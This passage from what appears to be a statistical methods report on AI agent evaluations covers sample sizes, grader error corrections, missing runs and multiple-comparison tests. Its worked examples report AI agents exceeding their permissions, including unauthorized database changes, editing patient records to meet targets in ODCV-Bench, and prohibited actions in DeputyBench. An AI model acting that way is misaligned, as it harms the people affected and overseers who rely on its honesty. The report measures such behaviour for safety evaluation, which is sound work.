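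The rule of three is a poor approximation for very small samples. Khurdi (2026, *No Task Fails Every Time*) repeatedly ran agents that could change a company database and looked for tasks on which an agent did damage every time. Five combinations of model and task produced damage, but none did so on every run. For the share of damage-producing combinations that do damage on every run, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 60%, while the exact formula gives 45%.

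Kaur stresses that a suite too small to compare two models can still be large enough to put an upper bound on one model's harm rate. If the true rate is 1%, 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of seeing no harmful responses below 5%, and seven of the eight suites are larger than that. Seeing none on AdvBench's 520 prompts puts the rate below 0.57% with 95% confidence, although a comparison on the same suite would usually miss a drop from 1% to 0.5%.

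The range of plausible failure rates also affects how much a clean result should change an evaluator's mind. A run of 520 prompts with no failures is about 14 times as probable at a failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%, but only 1.3 times as probable at 0.05% as at 0.1%. Kaur calculates that even 100,000 prompts without a failure would not shift the odds between a rate of around 1 in 100,000 and half that rate by a factor of two. Evidence about harms that rare has to come from something other than more prompts, such as attempts by a skilled attacker who would probably succeed against an unsafe model and fail against a safe one.

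If A and B both pass all 500 tasks, we can't tell which fails less often. Each failure rate is probably below 0.6%, but one could still be many times the other. Tango's 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.8 to +0.8 percentage points.

The rule also requires n to count independent tasks. If an agent runs 50 tasks ten times each without a failure, and its result on a given task is always the same, the bound is 5.8%, not the 0.6% that 500 independent tasks would give. Reports don't always say whether they count tasks or runs. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported four harmful cases among 328 prompts but sampled five responses to each prompt. Readers can calculate an interval for the share of prompts (0.33% to 3.09%), but not for the share of responses, which is closer to what users experience.

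### More runs or more tasks

Miller's sample-size formula separates the two kinds of noise. With K runs per task for each agent,

n = 7.85 × (task noise + run noise/K) / δ²

In Miller's example with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Unlimited answers would lower it only to 6.6 points.

The next table applies the formula to the erratic agents described earlier, whose run noise is 0.0250 and task noise 0.0089. The goal is again to detect a 1-point difference with 80% power. The last column gives the cost in units of one run of a task with both agents, assuming that writing a new task costs ten units.

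| Runs per task | Tasks needed | Runs per agent | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,660 | 2,660 | 29,300 |
| 2 | 1,680 | 3,360 | 20,200 |
| 5 | 1,090 | 5,460 | 16,400 |
| 10 | 890 | 8,950 | 17,900 |

If new tasks cost nothing, one run of each is the best use of a budget, because a new task averages out both kinds of noise. When tasks are expensive, the cheapest number of runs per task is approximately

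K = √((cost of a task / cost of a run by each agent) × (run noise / task noise))

For the erratic agents, this gives √(10 × 2.8), or about five runs per task. For the steady agents, which have no run noise, it gives zero, so the evaluator should run each task once and use the rest of the budget for new tasks.

Sometimes the tasks are fixed, as with a public benchmark, and only the number of runs can change. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks each agent then needs, using the formula

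runs = 2 × (2.80 × σ/δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the overall success rate between runs. At the median value they observed, 1.5 points, detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36 runs per agent and a 2-point improvement takes 9. At their lowest value, 0.7 points, 8 runs are enough for a 1-point improvement, and at their highest, 1.8 points, it takes 51.

These counts include only run noise, so they apply to differences on the 500 tasks, while the sample sizes above apply to differences across the population of tasks. Four runs each would be enough to detect the erratic agents' 1-point difference on the 500 tasks. For the population, their minimum detectable effect would be 1.2 points even with unlimited runs. For the steady agents, it would stay at 2.3 points regardless of the number of runs.

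Extra runs are also the right choice when the claim is about a single task. In Khurdi's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 made an unauthorized change on one task in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, a single run has an 84% chance of missing the problem, and it takes about 18 runs to reduce that chance below 5%. An evaluator who knows which actions would be most harmful may want many runs on the few tasks that test for them and one run on each of the others.

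### When only new sources help

New tasks add less precision than the formulas predict if they come from the same few sources. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this on mathematics problems built from templates, each of which produces many variants with different names and numbers. The standard deviation of scores on 100 problems was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. Variants of the same template are so similar that going from five to ten per template reduces the standard deviation by only about 2%.

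The effect was weaker on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software repositories. Forty tasks from two repositories gave about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random from the whole set.

Qiu also tested whether an evaluator can predict the loss of precision in advance. For the templates, a pilot on 15 of the original questions predicted that using ten templates would multiply the standard deviation by 3.49, and the measured factor was 3.52. These are medians over 20 ways of splitting the data, and individual predictions were off by up to 16%. For SWE-bench, the published results of ten earlier systems predicted the typical factor for 119 others to within 3%, provided the tasks came from at least two repositories. Results from three earlier systems predicted it nearly as accurately.

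The evaluator therefore starts by labelling each task's source, then estimates how similar outcomes are within a source, using earlier results or a pilot with at least 15 sources, and predicts the precision of each feasible design. In Qiu's example, a team with 100 problems wants a standard deviation of at most 4 points. Fifty templates with two variants each should give 3.9, while 20 templates with five variants each should give 6.4. Qiu's pilot took more model calls than the evaluation itself, so a pilot isn't worth running for a single decision, but it is worthwhile when a team tests many versions of an agent on the same kind of task.

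Qiu's results concern the score of one system. For a paired comparison, the evaluator needs to know how similar the differences between the two systems are within a source, and can estimate this from earlier paired results. In the clustered version of the running example, with 100 scenarios of five variants each, the standard error is 1.45 points. Doubling the number of variants per scenario would lower it only to about 1.40, while doubling the number of scenarios would lower it to 1.03. Detecting a 1-point difference with 80% power would take about 1,650 scenarios of five variants each, or more than 8,000 tasks.

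### Power calculated from the observed effect

All of these calculations need a difference that the evaluator chose for a reason, such as the smallest one that would change a decision. Using the observed difference instead, after a null contrast, gives "observed power", which adds nothing because it is the P value on another scale. Kotawala cites a 2001 paper by Hoenig and Heisey that criticised this practice.

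If the estimate is z standard errors from zero, the observed power is approximately the share of the standard normal distribution below z − 1.96. It is always 50% at a P value of 0.05 and 80% at 0.005. In the running example, z is 1.21 and the observed power is 23%. Every null contrast has an observed power below about 50%, so low observed power can't explain why a particular result was null.

Vadnere and Lonarkar's study of stored notes shows how this can look like extra information. Their first comparison, on 172 notes, found that rewriting raised agreement between models by 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from −0.014 to 0.033 and P = 0.46. They calculated a minimum detectable effect of 0.033, compared it with the observed 0.009, and concluded that the study would need 10 to 15 times as many notes. They then listed as a limitation that the study was "underpowered for the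 effect sizes observed".

The minimum detectable effect is useful because it depends only on the standard error. The factor of 10 to 15 is not useful, because it equals (2.80/z)², and z follows from the P value. Any study with P = 0.46 would get a factor of about 14, whatever it measured. By the same formula, the running example needs 5.3 times as many tasks, which is again about 2,700. That is a sensible target if a 1-point difference matters, but not if the only reason for choosing 1 point is that the first test found it.

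Whether the pilot was large enough depends on how large an improvement would justify rewriting the notes. If an improvement of 0.02 would be enough, the result is inconclusive, but if it would take 0.05, the null is bounded and the study was large enough.

Observed power can mislead after significant results too. *PEAR* (2026), which tests a method for having several models debate an answer, reports observed power for eight significant comparisons. It was at least 81% for seven of them and 59% for the eighth, which also had the largest P value, 0.044. The paper describes this as internally consistent and not a sign of an underpowered test. But the two numbers had to agree, since both measure how far the same result is from zero.

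Kotawala's own measure is the number of test questions divided by the number needed to detect the observed gap. Kotawala acknowledges that, for a single pair of systems, this ratio also adds no information to the P value. It can still be a useful warning when a result is barely significant. Two models on one leaderboard test differed by 0.46 points over 10,042 questions, with P = 0.049, but the test had only about half the questions needed to detect a gap of that size reliably.

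## Grading errors and missing runs

An interval computed from pass/fail scores assumes that every run was scored correctly. But graders make mistakes, and some runs crash before they can be graded. Suppose a grader wrongly fails 1% of successful runs. An agent that truly fails 200 of 500 tasks gets about 3 false failures, which hardly matters. An agent that truly fails 10 gets about 5, so about a third of its recorded failures are false.

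### How a grader changes the rates

A grader's sensitivity is the share of real failures that it marks as failures. Its specificity is the share of real passes that it marks as passes. For an agent with a true failure rate of p, the grader's failures are the real ones it catches plus the passes it gets wrong:

observed rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Collecting the terms in p gives

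observed rate = (1 − specificity) + J × p, with J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

J, or Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags passes as often as failures. (Many papers on graders count success as the positive outcome. That swaps sensitivity and specificity but leaves J unchanged.) If the grader has the same error rates for both agents, the first term cancels in the subtraction:

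observed difference = J × true difference

Suppose a grader has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and its errors on the two agents' runs are independent. In the running example, A's true failure rate of 3% would be measured as 0.9 × 3% + 1% × 97% = 3.7%, and B's 2% as 2.8%. The difference would shrink from 1.0 to 0.89 points. About 26% of A's flagged failures and 35% of B's would be false.

The added noise costs more than the shrinkage. Both agents pass 479 of the 500 tasks, and on average the grader wrongly splits 9.5 of these. Discordance rises from 3.4% to 5.1%, and the number of tasks needed to detect the difference nearly doubles:

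| Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed rates | Discordance | Tasks for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 3.0% and 2.0% | 3.4% | 2,660 |
| 90% | 100% | 2.7% and 1.8% | 3.2% | 3,100 |
| 100% | 99% | 4.0% and 3.0% | 5.3% | 4,210 |
| 90% | 99% | 3.7% and 2.8% | 5.1% | 5,020 |

When passes far outnumber failures, wrongly failing one pass in a hundred distorts the failure rate more than missing one failure in ten. A grader's overall agreement rate with people can hide this. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that use tools and images, compared its grader with the majority verdict of three experts on 100 runs and found agreement on 86. The grader caught 54 of the 56 real failures but also failed 12 of the 44 successes, which is a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 73%. These errors raised the sample's failure rate only from 56% to 66%, but at the same error rates, an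 agent that truly fails 2% of tasks would appear to fail 29%.

The paired bootstrap allows for the extra noise from grading mistakes, since those mistakes are already in the scores it resamples. But its interval is for the shrunken difference. If J is 0.5, a true difference of 4 points shrinks to 2. This shrinkage makes null contrasts more common and equivalence tests too easy to pass.

Grading errors can be correlated between agents. A wrong answer key tends to fail both agents on the same task, so it mostly cancels in the difference. Ten such tasks would raise the failure counts in the running example from 15 and 10 to about 25 and 20. The difference would still be 1.0 point, but the ratio would fall from 1.5 to 1.25. Faulty tasks can easily be this common. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, rechecked samples from fifteen older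 tests on which models already scored well. On most of these tests, more than half of the models' apparent failures came from wrong labels or badly written questions.

### A grader that treats the agents differently

If the error rates differ between agents, the observed difference has two more terms:

J_B × (p_A − p_B) + (sens_A − sens_B) × p_A + (spec_B − spec_A) × (1 − p_A)

When failures are rare, a gap in sensitivity has little effect on the observed difference because it is multiplied by p_A, but a gap in specificity shifts the difference by almost its full size. If specificity is 99% for A's runs and 98% for B's, B's observed failure rate becomes 3.8%, and its real advantage over A no longer shows. If both agents truly failed 2% of tasks, the same gap would make B look about 1 point worse. Running more tasks would narrow the interval but would not correct this bias.

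Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, found a large reversal of this kind. Four language models graded customer-service conversations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and Li compared their verdicts with a check of the final database. In the retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 9.0 points less often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet by the database check, but 17.8 points more often according to one grader, GPT-6 Sol (95% interval 11.8 to 24.1).

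The company's policy prohibited agents from calling a tool and messaging the customer in the same turn. Claude did both in every conversation, and GPT-4o did so much less often. The grader, GPT-6 Sol, cited this rule in 32% of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations and in none of its rejections of GPT-4o's. The database check doesn't test for compliance with the rule, so the grader was partly measuring something different from the check. Whether that counts as a grading error depends on whether the evaluator cares about the rule.

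A grader can also favour the stronger agent. In Li's main experiment, three models judged code changes by 35 coding agents without running them. They accepted a failed change more often when it came from a more capable agent. In 8 of 60 comparisons between versions, the interval based on the grader's verdicts showed an improvement that the software tests could not establish. These agents failed at least 22% of their tasks, so the effect may differ in size when failures are rare.

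### Checking the discordant tasks by hand

The easiest remedy is to have people regrade every task on which the two grades differ, ideally without knowing which agent produced which run. In the example, they would regrade about 25 tasks, or 50 runs. Regrading removes the false splits and reduces the number of tasks needed from about 5,000 to 3,000.

Regrading only the tasks with discordant grades does not restore the full difference. On average, about two of the 17 truly discordant tasks receive matching grades, usually because the grader missed the one real failure and passed both runs. These tasks are not rechecked, so the expected difference stays at 0.89 points. The bias is worse if the grader misses one agent's failures more often. If it caught 90% of A's failures but only half of B's, perfect regrading of the tasks with discordant grades would still inflate B's lead to 1.4 points.

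The FDA warns of the same problem in its guidance on diagnostic tests, because some laboratories recheck only the samples on which two tests disagree. It knows of no valid way to estimate a test's accuracy from those samples alone, and asks for at least some of the samples on which the tests agree to be rechecked too.

When failures are rare, the extra sample has to be large. The grader passes both agents on about 471 tasks. If people recheck a random 100 of these and find no missed failures, all 471 could still contain about a dozen, which is a lot compared with 17 discordant tasks. For an important 500-task comparison, regrading every task may be simplest.

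### Correcting the rates with a labelled sample

Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978 for disease screening. It solves the formula above for the true rate:

p = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / J

The evaluator estimates sensitivity and specificity from a labelled sample of runs that both people and the grader have scored. For agent A, the correction (0.0367 − 0.01)/0.89 recovers the failure rate of 3.0%. If the error rates are known and equal for both agents, the evaluator can correct the difference by dividing it by J. The standard error grows by the same factor, so the correction removes the shrinkage but cannot make a null contrast significant.

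Correcting a result with estimated error rates adds uncertainty. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The corrected figure was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty came from the specificity, which was estimated from only 32 people without the infection.

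Agent evaluations with rare failures have the same problem. With 100 labelled passes for each agent, uncertainty about the two specificities alone gives the corrected difference a standard error of 1.5 points. About 1,000 labelled passes per agent would reduce that to 0.5 points, but the whole test contains only 1,000 runs, so labelling them all would be less work. The correction makes more sense when the test is far larger than the labelled sample. Even then, most labels should go to passes. Under the variance formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the most precise estimate of A's rate would use about eleven labelled passes for every labelled failure.

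One labelled sample can serve both agents if the grader has the same error rates on each. The false-alarm terms then cancel and only J has to be estimated, which takes far fewer labels, but confirming that the specificities match to within half a point would again take thousands. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which the error rates differed. On a set of biology questions, one model was truly 4.8 points more accurate than another, but the raw grades put it 12.7 points behind, and the correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind. J was 0.09 for the first model's answers and 0.38 for the second's, and dividing by a small J magnifies any mismatch in error rates.

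Li got similar results. Reusing an old version's error rates for its successor raised the average error of a comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points, a factor of about five. Some increase is normal with graders this weak, but in simulations with equal error rates, the correction raised the error by a factor of only 1.7 on average.

Both authors prefer to label some tasks for the agents being compared and combine those labels with the grader's verdicts on the remaining tasks. This is safer, but adding the grader's verdicts may narrow the interval very little. With 80 labelled tasks, Li's average interval for a difference was 14.9 points wide using the labels alone and 14.2 using both.

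### Carrying grader uncertainty into the bootstrap

If an evaluator does correct the rates, the bootstrap has to vary the error rates as well as the tasks:

```
repeat 10,000 times:
    draw 500 tasks at random, with replacement, keeping both grades together
    for each agent:
        sens = draw from beta(failures caught + 1, failures missed + 1)
        spec = draw from beta(passes accepted + 1, passes flagged + 1)
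        rate = (share of drawn runs flagged + spec - 1) / (sens + spec - 1)
    record A's rate - B's rate
```

The counts in the two beta distributions come from each agent's labelled sample. If, for each agent, the grader missed 10 of 100 labelled failures and marked 1 of 100 labelled passes as a failure, the interval in the running example would be about −4 to +6 points, instead of −0.6 to +2.6 with perfect grades.

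*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a similar procedure to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers made similar points. In each of 10,000 rounds, it resampled 82 papers, redrew the grader's sensitivity and specificity from binomial distributions, and applied the correction. The binomial version fails if the labelled sample contains no false alarms, because every redraw then gives a specificity of 100%. Drawing from a beta distribution instead avoids this. Anglin found Wilson's method more accurate than the simple formula for a published interval around the grader's own error rates.

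### Runs without a score

Five missing runs in 500 are enough to account for the whole difference in the running example. Suppose that five of the 11 tasks that only A failed were really crashes. The result then depends on what the evaluator does with them:

| Treatment of the five crashes | Only A fails | Only B fails | Difference (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11 | 6 | 1.0 | −0.6 to 2.6 |
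| Drop the five tasks for both agents | 6 | 6 | 0.0 | −1.4 to 1.4 |
| Assume A would have passed | 6 | 6 | 0.0 | −1.4 to 1.4 |

The choice also affects the non-inferiority claim that B fails at most 1 point more often than A. The data support this claim only when crashes count as failures. In the other two rows, the 90% interval starts at −1.1, which is outside the 1-point margin.

The first step is to find out what caused each crash. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a large collection of agent tests, repeats a run after a provider outage or a failure to create the test environment, but not after the agent runs out of time or exceeds its context limit. *InfraBench* (2026), which has agents repair computer systems, also scores any damage the agent does to its own environment, because otherwise an agent could get a second attempt by breaking the test.

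The two causes are not always easy to distinguish. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of runs under strict memory and processor limits to 0.5% with no limits. Some models begin a task by installing large software packages, which can exhaust the memory, while others write the few functions they need. The same limit can therefore crash one agent more often than another. Both agents should run under identical limits, and the evaluator should publish those limits.

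Runs that hit the time limit can also pass. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) grades whatever state the agent left behind when its time ran out, and 11.8% of those runs passed.

Repeating a run is the best solution for a genuine infrastructure failure, as long as the decision to repeat it never depends on the score. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) ran eight agents three times per task, which produced 768 scored runs. Another 349 runs had no usable score, mostly because connections to the models failed or jobs were cancelled. *Accelerate Bench* filled the gaps with new or continued runs, and chose which runs to count based only on their completion time and status.

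If a run can't be repeated, many evaluators drop it, as *Group of Skills* (2026) does after infrastructure failures. In a paired comparison, they must also drop the other agent's run on that task. Dropping is fair if crashes are unrelated to how the run would have ended. When failures are rare, it gives nearly the same answer as assuming the run passed, as the table shows, so it understates the failure rate if crashes happen mostly on hard tasks. Anthropic found that most tasks that crashed under its strictest limits would have failed anyway. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that evaluators should still count the excluded runs, because a set that keeps losing runs no longer represents the intended sample.

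*SpatialBench* (2025), a test of biological data analysis, counts crashes as failures and calls this conservative. That is true for a single agent's success rate, but in a comparison it favours the agent that crashed less. Counting crashes as failures is conservative for the claim that B is no worse than A only if the crashes were B's. In a safety test, a crashed run is also no evidence that the agent would have refrained from a prohibited action, and *From Evidence to Action* (2026) explicitly declines to treat unscored runs as such evidence.

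Bounds avoid having to guess. Clinical trials use a "best-worst" and a "worst-best" scenario, which the analysis plan *Sedation, temperature and pressure after cardiac arrest and resuscitation* defines for patients with unknown outcomes. The first assumes good outcomes for everyone missing from one group and bad outcomes for everyone missing from the other, and the second reverses this. For two agents, the resulting range of differences has a simple width:

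(A's missing runs + B's missing runs) / number of tasks

If 0.5% of each agent's runs are missing, the range of possible differences in failure rate is already 1 percentage point wide. The trial's planners expected fewer than 5% of their main yes/no outcomes to be missing. In the running example, 5% would be 25 runs per agent, as many as the two agents' failures combined.

These bounds are often too wide to settle anything, but they show whether the missing runs could change the conclusion. *When and how should multiple imputation be used for handling missing data*, a guide for clinical trials, advises planning such analyses in advance. The bounds cover only uncertainty about the missing scores, so the evaluator should also compute an interval under each scenario to account for the choice of tasks. With A's five crashes, the two intervals together run from −1.4 to +2.6 points.

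## Published null contrasts read step by step

Three recent agent evaluations report null contrasts, some far more informative than others. A reader can take each one through the same steps:

1. Find the discordant counts, or estimate them.
2. Check which unit the bootstrap resampled.
3. Read both ends of the interval.
4. Compare the interval with a margin.
5. Ask how grading errors and missing runs could change the result.
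6. State the strongest claim that survives.

### AgentAbstain: a tie at the top

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, tested whether agents know when not to act. Each of their 263 task pairs contains one request the agent should carry out and a nearly identical one it should decline or query, for example because a booking number is missing. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both requests correctly, so each pair is what this report has so far called a task. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 59.5% of pairs and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%, the two highest pass rates among 17 models.

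Both models have usable results on 251 pairs. Gemini alone passed 35 of these and Opus alone passed 36, so 71 pairs (28%) are discordant, which is plenty for the normal approximation. The exact P value is 1.00, as it is for any split this even, however small the test.

The bootstrap resampled whole pairs within each of eight categories, keeping the two models' results together. This suits a claim about new tasks in the same categories, but it ignores any similarity between tasks that share one of the 42 simulated environments. Each model attempted each task once. Liu and colleagues ran another model, GPT-5.5, three times, and on average two runs disagreed on about 13% of pairs. Some of the disagreement between Gemini and Opus is therefore probably random variation between runs.

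The reported difference, Gemini's success rate minus Opus's, is −0.84 points, with a 95% interval from −7.2 to +5.5. The raw counts give (35 − 36)/251, or −0.40. The gap probably arises because the bootstrap weights all eight categories equally, although they contain between 30 and 39 pairs. Equal weighting reduces the effect of the largest category, where Gemini leads by 14 points. In the published category scores, Gemini leads by 0.2 points if categories are weighted equally and by about 0.7 if they are weighted by size, a shift of about 0.5 points, close to the 0.44-point gap. The choice of weighting hardly affects the conclusion, since the simple formula applied to the raw counts gives a similar interval, from −7.0 to +6.2.

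Over 1,000 such pairs, Gemini might pass anywhere from 72 fewer to 55 more than Opus. The paper sets no equivalence margin for this comparison. The 90% interval is roughly −6.2 to +4.5 points, which would support equivalence within 7 points but not within 5. Showing that the models are within 3 points of each other would take about 2,700 pairs, even if they were exactly equal.

The headline figures leave out nine of Gemini's pairs and four of Opus's, which ended without a usable response. Counting these as failures reverses the order and puts Opus ahead, 58.2% to 57.4%. This convention is arguably better for users, because 77 of the 83 runs without a usable response across all models had reached their 30-turn limit.

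The choice of judge matters even more. GPT-5.4 judged the responses and disagreed with the majority of three human annotators on only 4 of 200. Opus leads by 3.7 points when Claude Haiku 4.5 is the judge, and Gemini leads by 3.0 when GLM-5 is the judge. Haiku agreed with people less often than the other two judges did, so its result deserves less weight, but the bootstrap interval doesn't include any of the variation between judges.

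Although the models tied on pairs passed, they differed widely on the two kinds of request. Gemini completed 90% of the requests it should have carried out, compared with 76% for Opus, but it stopped correctly on only 65% of the others, compared with 79% for Opus. The models' separate 95% intervals don't overlap on either measure. The test therefore shows that Gemini completes more legitimate work and Opus stops more reliably, but it can't show which model passes more pairs, and that gap could be as large as about 7 points. Both findings apply to the models in the harnesses tested. In a different harness, Opus passed 64.1% of pairs.

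### ODCV-Bench: equal rates and a perfect score

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) gave agents targets they could not meet honestly. In one scenario, the agent must invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify, and it has permission to edit the patient records. The benchmark, ODCV-Bench, has 40 scenarios with two wordings each, so each of the 12 models had 80 runs. A panel of AI judges decided whether each run contained a deliberate violation.

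The appendix gives paired intervals for selected comparisons:

| Comparison | Difference in violation rate (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 minus Gemini 3.1 Pro | +19.1 | 3.7 to 34.9 |
| Grok-4.20 minus Qwen3.6-27B | +19.1 | 5.2 to 32.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro minus GPT-5.5 | +22.5 | 6.2 to 38.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro minus Qwen3.6-27B | 0.0 | −16.2 to 16.2 |
| Llama-4-Maverick minus Claude Opus 4.7 | +16.2 | 7.8 to 26.0 |

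Li and colleagues resampled whole scenarios, keeping both wordings and both models together. The scenario is the right unit because its two wordings form a cluster.

Gemini and Qwen each committed violations in 43.8% of runs. The paper rightly does not claim that they differ, but the result doesn't show that they are equally safe either. The standard error is 8.3 points, or 6.6 runs out of 80, so the squared per-scenario differences in violation counts must sum to about 44. Each scenario adds at most 4 to that sum, when the models disagree on both of its wordings, so they must have disagreed on at least 22 runs across at least 11 scenarios. The null result is inconclusive for any margin below about 14 points. Showing that the models are within 5 points of each other would take roughly 940 scenarios.

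Claude Opus 4.7 committed no violations, so its bootstrap interval runs from 0 to 0. Li and colleagues warn against reading this as certainty and add an exact upper bound:

1 − 0.025^(1/40) = 8.8%

The bound applies to the probability that a new scenario leads to a violation under at least one of its wordings. Treating the 80 runs as independent would have lowered the bound to 4.5%, but the design does not justify that assumption.

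The same collapse affects the last row of the table. Because Opus contributes only zeros, the interval for the difference is just Llama's own interval and allows for no uncertainty about Opus. An exact test avoids this problem. Llama committed violations in 10 scenarios and Opus in none, and a split of 10 to 0 has a P value of 0.002. Llama lost six runs to environment errors, but these could not have reversed the result. The claim that Opus commits fewer violations than Llama on scenarios like these therefore still holds, provided the judges' verdicts, which no person checked, are right.

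### Four families worse, five better

Li and colleagues also compared nine of the models with their predecessors. The point estimate of the violation rate rose in four product families and fell in five. The table lists the changes in order of approximate P value, calculated from the width of each interval (for Claude Opus, from the exact test). The last two columns give thresholds for nine simultaneous tests.

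| Family | Change (points) | 95% interval | P | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | +22.8 | 11.3 to 34.8 | 0.0001 | 0.0056 | 0.0056 |
| GPT | +14.9 | 4.9 to 26.2 | 0.006 | 0.0063 | 0.011 |
| Gemini Pro | −11.8 | −26.0 to 2.3 | 0.10 | 0.0071 | 0.017 |
| MiniMax | −6.6 | −15.0 to 1.8 | 0.12 | 0.0083 | 0.022 |
| Qwen, large | −6.7 | −22.3 to 9.6 | 0.41 | 0.010 | 0.028 |
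| GLM | −5.4 | −20.0 to 9.3 | 0.47 | 0.013 | 0.033 |
| Qwen, small | +4.5 | −11.8 to 21.2 | 0.59 | 0.017 | 0.039 |
| Kimi | +1.2 | −11.2 to 15.0 | 0.86 | 0.025 | 0.044 |
| Claude Opus | −1.3 | −3.9 to 0.0 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

The count of four against five supports very little, because it gives a change of 23 points the same weight as a change of one run. Two of the nine families changed by only one run, Claude Opus from one violation to none and Kimi from 26 to 27. Even if the nine families were a random sample and every observed direction of change were correct, the share of families that improve could be anywhere from 21% to 86%.

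Both significant changes are increases. They support the narrower claim that a newer model can be less safe than the one it replaces. The paper treats this as its main claim.

Testing nine families makes a false alarm more likely. *Subgroup analysis and multiple outcomes*, a chapter of a biostatistics course, notes that 20 comparisons at the 5% level produce one significant result on average when no effect exists. With nine independent tests at that level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 37%. Comparing every pair of the 12 models would take 66 tests.

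Holm's method limits the chance of one or more false alarms to 5%. The analyst sorts the P values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/9, the next with 0.05/8 and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. Grok's P value is well below its threshold, and GPT's is just below its own.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings, here to 5%. The analyst compares the k-th smallest P value with 0.05 × k/9, finds the largest P value that is at or below its threshold, and accepts that finding and all those with smaller P values. The 5% limit holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence. The method accepts the same two families as Holm here, but GPT passes by a wider margin. Holm is better for a few planned claims that must each be right, while Benjamini–Hochberg suits a broad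 search whose findings will be tested again.

Neither method corrects for differences in how the runs were graded. Li and colleagues excluded each judge's verdicts on its own runs, so GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 had three judges, while the older versions apparently had all four. With all four judges, GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 would each have had three fewer violations. GPT's increase would have been about 11 points instead of 15 and would probably have missed Holm's threshold. Grok's would have been 19 points instead of 23. Excluding the same judge from both versions of a model would make the comparison fairer.

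### Significant in one family, not in another

The violation rate rose significantly in the GPT family but not in the small Qwen family. This might seem to show that the GPT family deteriorated more. But the difference between the two changes is 14.9 − 4.5 = 10.4 points, and its standard error is

√(5.4² + 8.4²) = 10.0 points

The 95% interval for that difference runs from about −9 to +30 points, so the data don't show which family deteriorated more. (The calculation treats the changes as independent although they share scenarios. A bootstrap that recomputes both changes in each replicate would avoid this assumption.)

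Gelman and Stern described this error in *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant* (2006). Their point applies to P values that are far apart, as well as to the familiar case of 0.049 and 0.051, which are practically the same. In the blog post *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), Gelman compares P values of 0.2 and 0.005, which most researchers would read as no evidence and strong evidence. The corresponding estimates are 1.28 and 2.81 standard errors from zero. If they come from two identical experiments, they differ by 1.53 standard errors, but the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of either estimate. The difference is therefore only 1.08 times its own standard error, which gives P = 0.28.

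Readers of agent evaluations can make the same mistake when a table marks significant results with a star. A safeguard may work equally well for models A and B even if its reduction in failures is statistically significant only for A. To claim that the two effects differ, an evaluator has to compute an interval for the difference between them.

### DeputyBench: narrower nulls

The office tests by Zhao and Lin include a controlled experiment with more informative nulls. They wrote four versions of each of 29 tasks, varying whether the request reminded the agent to check for permission and whether the deciding evidence was available in a single lookup or spread over several records. Six models attempted every version in two rounds, each with one run where the action was permitted and one where it was not. In the 1,392 runs without permission, the models took a prohibited action 69 times, 30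 with the reminder and 39 without.

The analysis plan named three primary comparisons:

| Effect of the reminder | Reduction in harmful runs (points) | 95% interval | Holm-adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence in one lookup | 0.3 | −2.6 to 2.9 | 0.84 |
| Evidence in several records | 2.3 | −0.6 to 5.2 | 0.37 |
| Difference between these effects | 2.0 | −0.9 to 4.9 | 0.37 |

The last column shows the other common form of Holm's method, which multiplies P values instead of lowering thresholds. It multiplies the smallest unadjusted P value, about 0.12, by three, which gives about 0.37. It multiplies the next, about 0.18, by two, which gives slightly less than 0.37. Because an adjusted P value may not be smaller than the one before it, the second is raised to match the first.

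The bootstrap resampled whole tasks, each with all its versions, models and rounds. The intervals extend 2.7 to 2.9 points to either side of the estimate, well within the planned 5 points and far less than the 16 points for Gemini and Qwen. All three 90% intervals lie between −5 and +5, so these nulls are bounded at a 5-point margin. This label is descriptive, because the plan used 5 points as a precision target, not as an equivalence margin for these comparisons.

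A 5-point margin is wide here because only 5% of the runs were harmful. When the evidence was in several records, the harm rate was 6.0% without the reminder and 3.7% with it. The interval includes reductions of up to 5.2 points, so the reminder might prevent most of the harm or none of it. The intervals are narrow partly because harmful runs were rare.

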